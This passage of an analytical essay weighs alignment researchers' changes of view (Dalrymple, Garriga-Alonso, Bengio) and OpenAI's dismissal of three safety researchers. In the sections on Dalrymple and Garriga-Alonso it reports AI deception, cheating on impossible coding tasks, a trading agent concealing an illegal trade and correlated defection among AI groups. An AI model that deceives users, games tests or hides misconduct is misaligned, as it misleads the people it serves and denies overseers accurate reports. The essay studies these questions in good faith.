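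Two months later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The news broke on October 1, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's explanation. A week later the researchers published a letter denying the accusation. They warned that how OpenAI had described the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

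Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and he believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

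Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The company may have had a legitimate complaint that it cannot describe without revealing more, and people who have lost their jobs have their own reasons to present the dispute as one of principle. Whoever is right, if the remaining staff think that passing bad news to an evaluator could end their careers, less bad news will get out. Good news from OpenAI, including any later declaration that alignment is solved, will then be weaker evidence, because listeners can no longer assume that they would have heard the bad news.

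Hubinger's post and the July letter also expressed general opinions, whereas Korbak and Balesni, who were dismissed, were dealing with outsiders on the details. Other researchers need such details to check whether alignment is solved. A developer could let its staff say freely that AI might kill everyone and still make it risky for them to share the test result that would help people find out whether it will.

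### Status among old allies and new ones

Status can give a pessimist a reason to change sides or a reason not to. A famous pessimist who changed sides would get interviews, invitations from officials and access to people who had ignored the warnings. Developers might show them unreleased models. The change of mind could also lead to a second career, as it did for Lynas, who went on to work with an organisation promoting the crops he had once opposed. Less famous pessimists would gain much less, because few people would notice the change.

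Optimism can also be socially comfortable even when it brings no fame. In his reply to Hubinger, Yudkowsky argued that early AI researchers wildly overestimated their progress because nobody with enough authority made them consider less pleasant thoughts. He compared them to alchemists and the first psychoanalysts, who encouraged one another in the same way. A pessimist who moved into a hopeful group would face fewer objections to good news than before. But the argument applies to any close group, including pessimists, who can just as easily discourage one another from questioning bad news.

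The losses are harder to estimate, since they depend on how former allies react. Carlsmith's harshest critic came close to accusing him of dishonesty, even though he had changed only his job and not his mind. But 16 readers marked that they disagreed with the critic, and only three that they agreed. Garriga-Alonso tested the same sort of audience more directly when he commented on Hubinger's post that alignment was on track to be solved. After 19 votes, his comment had a net score of just 2. One reader thought people were voting to protect an identity built on AI risk, while another just found the comment tiring to answer. Garriga-Alonso himself said people on the site had been extremely kind to him.

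A longtime leader who declared alignment solved would probably have a much harder time than either of them. Readers can dismiss an optimist in the comments, but donors and staff who had followed Yudkowsky for years would want to know why they had given up money or other careers. Some might feel relieved, and others betrayed.

Staying a pessimist has rewards too. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book, an organisation and a public that looks to them whenever something goes wrong, as often happened in 2026. When an AI company's chief executive talks about slowing down, someone who has warned of disaster for years gains standing by repeating the warning. Pessimists may therefore be reluctant to reverse their position partly because they enjoy the standing it gives them, which would make the lack of a reversal weaker evidence that alignment is unsolved. Soares's decision not to save for retirement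 suggests that he believes his warnings, but he could still benefit from repeating them.

### When a reversal costs the speaker anything

The sacrifice in a reversal is what the speaker loses by it minus what they gain, at the time they speak. A pessimist who still works among other pessimists and has no prospect of a job elsewhere could lose a great deal by declaring alignment solved. If the same person had already joined a developer, they would lose much less by saying the same thing, because the critics would have written them off long before and their new colleagues would be pleased. Carlsmith has already taken part of the loss by joining a developer, so a later reversal would count for less as a sacrifice than if he had made it from Open Philanthropy.

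A pessimist also loses less by reversing gradually. They can first praise current models, then call alignment solvable, then say that present methods will probably be enough. Each statement upsets a few old allies and wins a few new ones. By the time the person says "solved", nobody is surprised and little of the old reputation remains to lose, even though the last statement completely contradicts the original warnings. Listeners should therefore consider what the speaker stood to lose at the time of the announcement rather than ten years earlier.

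Even alignment researchers at a developer have something to lose by declaring alignment solved, because the company would then need fewer of them and could cut their team's budget. Garriga-Alonso accepted this consequence and quit. An employee with valuable shares might still gain overall, because if regulators trusted the company to build superintelligence, the shares could rise by far more than the lost salary. A consultant who has no shares and whose income depends on alignment remaining unsolved would have a stronger claim to be speaking against their own interest.

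Pessimists can make their reversals more costly, or at least less profitable. They could sell or give away any AI shares before they speak, decline offers from developers for several years, and give away their speaking fees. These steps wouldn't remove the influence of friends and colleagues, or the bias that comes from taking a side, which the E-Settle agents showed however they were paid. To address those, they could ask a researcher who is still pessimistic to examine their reasons before the announcement, and publish the reply with their statement.

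## AI researchers who became less worried in 2025 and 2026

Some of the researchers who became less worried about AI risk in 2025 and 2026 didn't work at AI developers, so a job at one can't explain every change of mind. David Dalrymple (davidad) lowered his p(doom) from above 70% to below 5%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote that alignment is solved for the current kind of model, and Yoshua Bengio became more hopeful because of his own research. None of the three has claimed that alignment is solved for systems more capable than people.

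| | Dalrymple | Garriga-Alonso | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of worry | About nine years, after an earlier period of optimism | A few years in safety research | About three years |
| Claim in 2026 | Risk below 5%, and "on track" | Solved for current models, open for future ones | More hopeful than before |
| Kind of change | Return to an old view | The problem proved easier than expected | A new method might work |
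| Interests | Gave up the premise of his own programme, then began work based on the new view | Quit a safety job, but still supervises alignment projects | Leads the research he finds promising |
| Evidence others can check | Some experiments, but mainly his own conversations with models | Published tests and arguments | A design that others can examine |

### Dalrymple's estimates

Until 2026, Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme started from the assumption that nobody could trust a powerful AI, and Dalrymple compares its approach to handling uranium. Researchers would keep the AI in a secure container, give it precisely defined tasks, and use its work only if it came with a mathematical proof that the work met the requirements.

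In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that he and the researcher Andrew Critch both had a p(doom) of 70-something percent in 2022. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. By the time of the interview, his estimate was below 5%.

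Dalrymple's odds against survival fell about 12-fold in January, using the midpoints of his ranges. To justify that change, his evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favour of survival. The largest fall in the worried group of the 2023 forecasting project was 3.5-fold.

When the host, Nathan Labenz, suggested it was all solved, Dalrymple answered only that he thought things were on track. He later added that even a 5% chance of doom is a lot for humanity to take on.

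His figure also leaves out some outcomes that other people would call disasters, such as a somewhat dystopian concentration of power, which he gives a 20–30% chance. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals and davidad discuss his view that recognisably human systems should not try to keep control of the future. He wants AIs to be good rather than obedient, and to be able to revise their values even against the opinions of their creators. Someone who fears a permanent loss of human control could accept everything he says about the models and still expect that loss.

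### A return to an older view

In 1999, when he was eight, Dalrymple read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and came to believe that extremely intelligent machines would also be wise, a view he held for ten or fifteen years. Around 2012, in some of his first comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI pessimists write, he said he wasn't worried about AI risk. He later retracted those comments.

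Google DeepMind's Go-playing programs changed his mind. In the interview he singles out AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without any human examples and then beat the version that had studied human play. He reasoned that if a machine could become so good at strategy without learning from people, another could become dangerous without becoming wise. He spent some time on philosophy at Oxford looking for a way around this problem, but couldn't see how to turn wisdom into a score that training could maximise, so he went to work on containment.

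By January 2026 Dalrymple was tempted to withdraw his retraction, and he told a critic that he had been right the first time. This makes his reversal less surprising than it looks from the numbers alone. Under Cukierman and Tommasi's rule, listeners should measure how far a statement is from the speaker's known leaning. Dalrymple's current view is very far from his 2022 estimate but very close to the view he formed as a child and kept into his twenties. Returning to an old belief may also take less evidence than adopting a new one, since the arguments for it are familiar and the return vindicates one's younger self.

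Still, he spent years on a plan that made sense mainly if AI was dangerous, and he publicly gave up its central premise. He also disclosed his earlier optimism, so readers can take it into account.

### What he thinks the models have learned

Dalrymple set out his reasons most clearly in *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects to coordinate people in favour of slowing AI down. He argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models learned a "natural abstraction" of good. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently because it describes something real, as ancient Chinese and Babylonian mathematicians both arrived at the quadratic equation.

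He still thinks that an AI could be brilliant at strategy and have no morals. But in practice, he says, the most efficient way to build a capable AI has been to train it on nearly everything people have written. A model that learns human concepts this way, and looks for more coherent versions of them, also learns about goodness. He thinks today's models are in the right "basin", meaning that if they kept reflecting and improving themselves, they would probably become better, though he does not claim they are flawless.

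Part of Dalrymple's evidence is public. Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training in one virtue should strengthen the others. He calls OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar and blames its training, which he thinks rewarded passing automated tests too heavily. He expects companies to correct such mistakes because customers don't want a model that lies.

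The experiments suggest that a model's faults are connected. They don't show how far training can push a model towards good, or whether the connection would hold in a system more capable than people. One reader of the debate argued that a model may learn what good means without acting on it. Dalrymple partly agrees. He distinguishes between learning the concept, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone tries to prevent this, and he doesn't think current models do the last.

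Labenz asked about an AI that could do three months' work from one instruction but had a one in 1,000 chance of betraying its user along the way. Dalrymple thought this was a fair description and proposed using groups of AIs. He said that if each of 20 AIs has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on any day, a majority will never vote to defect.

That is true if they fail independently. If all 20 share a fault that makes them defect together, the group fails on one day in 1,000, which gives a 31% chance of a failure within a year. Dalrymple thinks that giving the AIs different instructions would probably make them diverse enough, though he would also like them to come from different companies. But he believes that one of Anthropic's training methods has taught Claude to behave ruthlessly whenever it thinks it is playing a game. Different instructions might not remove a fault like that.

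He divides the remaining 5% into five dangers of about one percentage point each, including engineered diseases and a military first strike. Only one of the five is that he is wrong about AIs tending towards wisdom. If his old estimate of about 75% would be correct in that case, then to keep this danger down to one point he would have to be almost 99% sure that he is right. That is a lot of confidence for someone who has already changed his mind twice on this question.

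### Alfour's objections

Alfour replied that neither people nor language models have discovered a natural concept of good. If they had, he said, it should help to answer hard questions, such as those about abortion and eugenics. Dalrymple addressed both, saying, for instance, that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight. Alfour objected that it has weight for many people, and Dalrymple agreed that it wasn't neutral.

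This doesn't refute Dalrymple, who said he had not fully grasped the concept. He argues elsewhere that physicists disagree about how to reconcile their two best theories, yet no one concludes there are no laws of physics. But physicists agree on which experiments their theories must explain, whereas he and Alfour could not agree on what would count as a correct moral answer.

They also disagreed about how to interpret the models' behaviour. Alfour said that Claude Opus regularly deceived him and that he would expect a society of a million copies to keep lying. Dalrymple agreed that models often try to deceive their users, but he blamed the way companies train them to write code and the hostile instructions programmers give them. He said his claim was about the models' sense of morality, which they don't yet act on reliably.

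This defence makes Dalrymple's view hard to test, because he can count good behaviour as evidence of the models' character and attribute bad behaviour to their training. The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 seems to count against the idea that models have learned to be good, but it is also a poor test of his view, because he had already said in January that he expected a mixture of good agents, deceptive agents and some that pursue dangerous goals.

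Still, both men said in advance what they would count as progress. Alfour wanted to see, among other things, reliable solutions to coordination problems and widely accepted answers to some old moral disputes. Dalrymple gave a date, predicting that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would have dissolved by 2032, though it will be difficult to judge whether it has.

Some have also questioned the theory behind Dalrymple's idea of good. He suggests that minds in different possible worlds, which can never contact one another, would settle on similar values because each could predict that the others would do the same. In his view, the largest such coalition determines what is ethical. A reader called this a promissory note and asked whether the coalition would be compatible with people flourishing in the near term. Vals, a pseudonymous board member of the French Centre for AI Safety,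 asked whether people who act on theories of this kind generally do well. Dalrymple said he had done all right, but that he held the theory because it made old questions, such as why anything exists, less puzzling.

### Evidence from conversation

Dalrymple's confidence came back mainly because he talked to the models. He had questioned each new language model from GPT-2 onwards to see whether it was becoming wise, and had always decided it wasn't. In 2025, he thought Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were going in the right direction. He has since found most new models better still, although he considered Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 a step backwards.

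He thinks that existing benchmarks measure this quality poorly and that question-and-answer tests miss it completely. He says some people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. In the interview, he said this evidence was too personal to transfer. He did not believe the models had fooled him, but he told listeners it would be wrong to update "on the weight of my conviction".

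The best-known convert so far has told his audience not to treat his conversion as strong evidence. He was less cautious about training methods, saying that staff at AI companies could cite him when arguing against rewarding models for passing automatic tests, because he used to be the strongest advocate of formal verification in AI safety.

Alfour had expected conversations with models to restore Dalrymple's confidence. He was reluctant to publicly analyse someone who had politely answered his questions for 45 minutes. Dalrymple replied that many readers would decide whether to listen to him at all based on this point, so the two agreed to discuss in general terms how people should treat what they learn from hours of talking to AI.

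Alfour thinks people adapt to whatever they spend time with. They begin to associate ideas that keep appearing together, develop a taste for small differences, and imagine how it would react to their thoughts. He believes this happens to everyone, however intelligent or detached, and that models are particularly bad to spend time with because their answers depend so much on the person asking. Someone who keeps asking a model about wisdom may mostly get back their own ideas, expressed more fluently.

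Dalrymple acknowledged the danger. He said he would have stayed away from language models if he had cared only about his own epistemic integrity, and that it would be best if some people refused to use them. He thought the risk was worth taking because he considered himself unusually good at understanding what goes on inside them. He compares different versions of a model, and the same version under different instructions, and doubts both what the model says and whether it "believes" what it says. In late 2024 and again in 2025, he stopped talking to models for a week and consulted people before deciding whether to continue.

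Dalrymple advises other users to insist on honesty and learn to notice increasingly subtle deceptions. Alfour considers this advice harmful. He argued that people who object to every lie they catch may eventually be left with the lies they can't catch, and mistake this for honesty. Dalrymple answered that he had never reached that point and still noticed subtle deceptions every day. This suggests that he is attentive, but also that the models are still regularly deceptive.

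Dalrymple suggests that listeners collect their own evidence by spending about $50 on a service that lets them write a model's basic instructions, then showing real curiosity for a dozen turns before asking deep questions. Many people might well be impressed. But if a model can seem wise without being good, this procedure will mislead them all in the same way, so their agreement would add little evidence.

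How much his conviction should count depends on how easily a model that merely seemed good could have convinced him. Suppose, for illustration, that good models had an 80% chance of convincing him and models that merely seemed good had a 40% chance. His conviction would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise a listener's belief that the models are good from 10% to 18%. Nobody knows the real value of the second figure, and it has probably risen as models have become better at conversation.

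Dalrymple reports that Critch's p(doom) has also fallen, to below 50%, partly because of their talks. If so, the two men's changes of mind are not independent evidence. Labenz also had the model Claude Fable 5 write and voice the introduction to the interview. Dalrymple thinks this model is back on track, so listeners first heard about his case from one of the systems he was judging. The introduction included a warning to discount it for that reason.

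### Ivan Vendrov's dilemma

Ivan Vendrov, who considers Dalrymple one of the people who understand AI's existential risks best, started a discussion of the debate on LessWrong. He wrote that if Dalrymple was right, technical alignment was basically solved and alignment researchers could stop working on it. If Dalrymple was wrong, AI models had convinced an expert that they had a property he used to consider extraordinarily difficult to achieve. In that case, Vendrov wrote, the field should probably keep a reserve of researchers who never talk to models.

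Vendrov soon conceded that his summary did not fairly represent Dalrymple's view and added Dalrymple's own words to the post. Another reader pointed out that Dalrymple had claimed only a better starting point, not that technical alignment was solved.

The choice also leaves out more ordinary explanations. One reader suggested that talking to models does provide some evidence about them, but that Dalrymple was overconfident about how much. The same reader thought models might behave well today because of researchers' hard work, which would be a poor reason for the researchers to stop. Vendrov answered that he didn't expect conclusive evidence either way, so in practice the researchers couldn't stop working.

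Other readers asked how conversations with present models could reveal what later ones would do. One compared this to evolution producing a well-behaved hindbrain and then adding a prefrontal cortex. This objection applies even if nobody was misled, because Dalrymple could judge Claude Opus 4.5 very well and still be wrong about its successors.

### Manipulation or affection

Part of the discussion was about Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who has also spent more than 1,000 hours with language models. Vendrov thought Janus was similarly convinced. A forum moderator worried that so much contact had affected Janus's judgement. The moderator's main example was an AI agent's comment about its own experiments. The moderator thought it looked much like the AI-written submissions that the site rejects every day, but Janus had vouched that its claims were true and that the agent had run the experiments.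 The moderator acknowledged that the comment might contain something others had missed.

A second reader thought this showed only a difference in taste, and suggested that if Janus was making a mistake at all, the most likely cause was affection. People tend to grow fond of what they study, so economists play down the horrors of capitalism, and people fascinated by war play down its horrors. Such people usually know far more about the subject than their critics do, and may be right about most of it. The reader also loved the models, and asked others to speak up if that affection was distorting the reader's own judgement.

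This explanation is easier to believe than manipulation because it doesn't require the models to have any plan. It also predicts that a fond observer might describe a model's character accurately but underestimate the chance that it will one day do something terrible. Another participant suggested that the longer someone talks to a pleasant AI, the more unthinkable it might feel that the AI would ever betray them.

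Some readers argued that long contact with models is a source of original ideas. One sceptic asked for results that an outsider could recognise, such as better software or art, and said that people only ever produced examples of models behaving strangely. Someone proposed skill at getting past the models' safety rules as evidence, but couldn't find a published example. This matters for Dalrymple's claim because listeners have to decide whether his hours of practice have given him a real skill. Such skill would be fairly easy to test. Experienced users could spend two hours with a new model and predict how often it would cheat on tasks they had not seen, and researchers could compare their predictions with those of ordinary testers.

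Several people were more worried about staff at AI companies, who may talk to unreleased models all day and whose colleagues do the same. If a model distorted one person's judgement, their colleagues would have trouble noticing. The participants offered no evidence that this had happened. But selling one's shares would not remove this possible source of bias, and Dalrymple's case suggests that it could also affect researchers outside the companies.

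### Garriga-Alonso's claim about current models

Garriga-Alonso has relied more on evidence that others can check. He wrote in *Adrià Garriga Alonso*, a profile from his time at the research organisation FAR AI, that humanity would probably lose control of its future if things remained as they were. He argued that researchers did not know how to make an AI pursue human values, and that each generation of AI would help to build the next. His warning was conditional, so he had less to retract than someone who had predicted disaster whatever researchers did.

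In November 2025 he published an essay on LessWrong arguing that alignment will happen by default. He said he was not fully convinced and invited readers to attack its weak points.

One of Garriga-Alonso's examples came from a well-known test in which an AI stock trader made an illegal trade and concealed it. He thought the scenario hinted that the AI's managers wanted it to do this. The rate of such behaviour fell to almost 0% when the testers clearly forbade it and rose to almost 100% when they clearly encouraged it. In another study, researchers trained a model with the help of a lie detector and cut its lies from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso also noted that people can read much of the models' reasoning and that nobody had seen a model plotting to take over the world.

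Readers replied with counterexamples. One cited Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on 35% of a set of impossible programming tasks even when asked to say if a task was unreasonable. Another had asked ChatGPT for passages from a scanned document and received invented quotations. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document and said the result had changed his mind a little. He also accepted that nobody yet knew whether alignment would last in systems that keep learning after release.

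He mainly argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls down. According to Transformer, he thinks this is possible because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models cost too much and improve too slowly during training, and progress has been extremely smooth. In his view, each aligned model can also help researchers align the next one.

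Simon Lermen, who wrote a long reply to Garriga-Alonso and then debated him, said that people may get only one attempt and that current methods are too weak to work on much stronger systems. As in Yudkowsky's argument about space probes, the question is whether mistakes will stay small and visible. Garriga-Alonso's comparison with bridges holds as long as people survive a failure and can try again. One listener still mostly disagreed with him after the debate but gave his view a more than 20% chance of being right. The listener worried that an AI might sincerely value kindness but understand it slightly differently from people, and that this might become apparent only once the AI was powerful.

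AI progress has looked less smooth in 2026. Lermen counted three substantial jumps in ability within six months. The jumps don't prove that one model could overpower all the others, but they weaken one of Garriga-Alonso's reasons for thinking that none will. Lermen was still worried. He expects a system smarter than its developers to appear aligned, and the developers to start handing over control of resources because that is faster.

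Garriga-Alonso made his strongest statement after leaving his job. On his page for the research-training programme MATS (*Adrià Garriga-Alonso*), he writes that alignment is solved "for models in the current paradigm". A headline without that qualifier would read as a declaration that the whole problem was solved. He adds that future models still carry a risk, especially if companies train them heavily on outcomes or let them update themselves continuously.

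Although he quit, he still offers to supervise two safety researchers, and one of the projects he suggests is to imitate the training of such future models on a small scale and see what goes wrong. His departure is therefore weaker evidence of his confidence than it first seemed. He also invites readers to talk to current models and see how nice they are, which is close to Dalrymple's argument, although he has published other evidence too.

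### Bengio's hope for a different kind of AI

In January 2026, Bengio, who had been publicly worried only since about 2023, said his own research programme had made him more optimistic. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025, is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without goals of its own. People could also use it to check what other AIs were about to do.

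He was not taking back his warnings, since a new method could be safe even if today's are dangerous. But he was judging his own project, and inventors tend to be hopeful about their inventions. LawZero also needs money and staff, which are easier to attract with a promising idea.

Bengio has an advantage over Dalrymple because other researchers can look for flaws in his design and test early versions of it, but they can't examine what Dalrymple felt in his conversations. Even if the design works, it will reduce the danger only if the companies that build the most capable AIs use it.

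Bengio and Dalrymple know each other's work well and wrote a paper together in 2024 about AI with guaranteed safety, but Bengio's optimism does little to support Dalrymple's because their reasons differ. Dalrymple believes that AIs with goals are becoming good, while Bengio thinks people may be able to manage without giving an AI goals at all. If Dalrymple is right, much of Bengio's caution is unnecessary. Bengio's approach could succeed completely even if Dalrymple has misjudged every model he has talked to.
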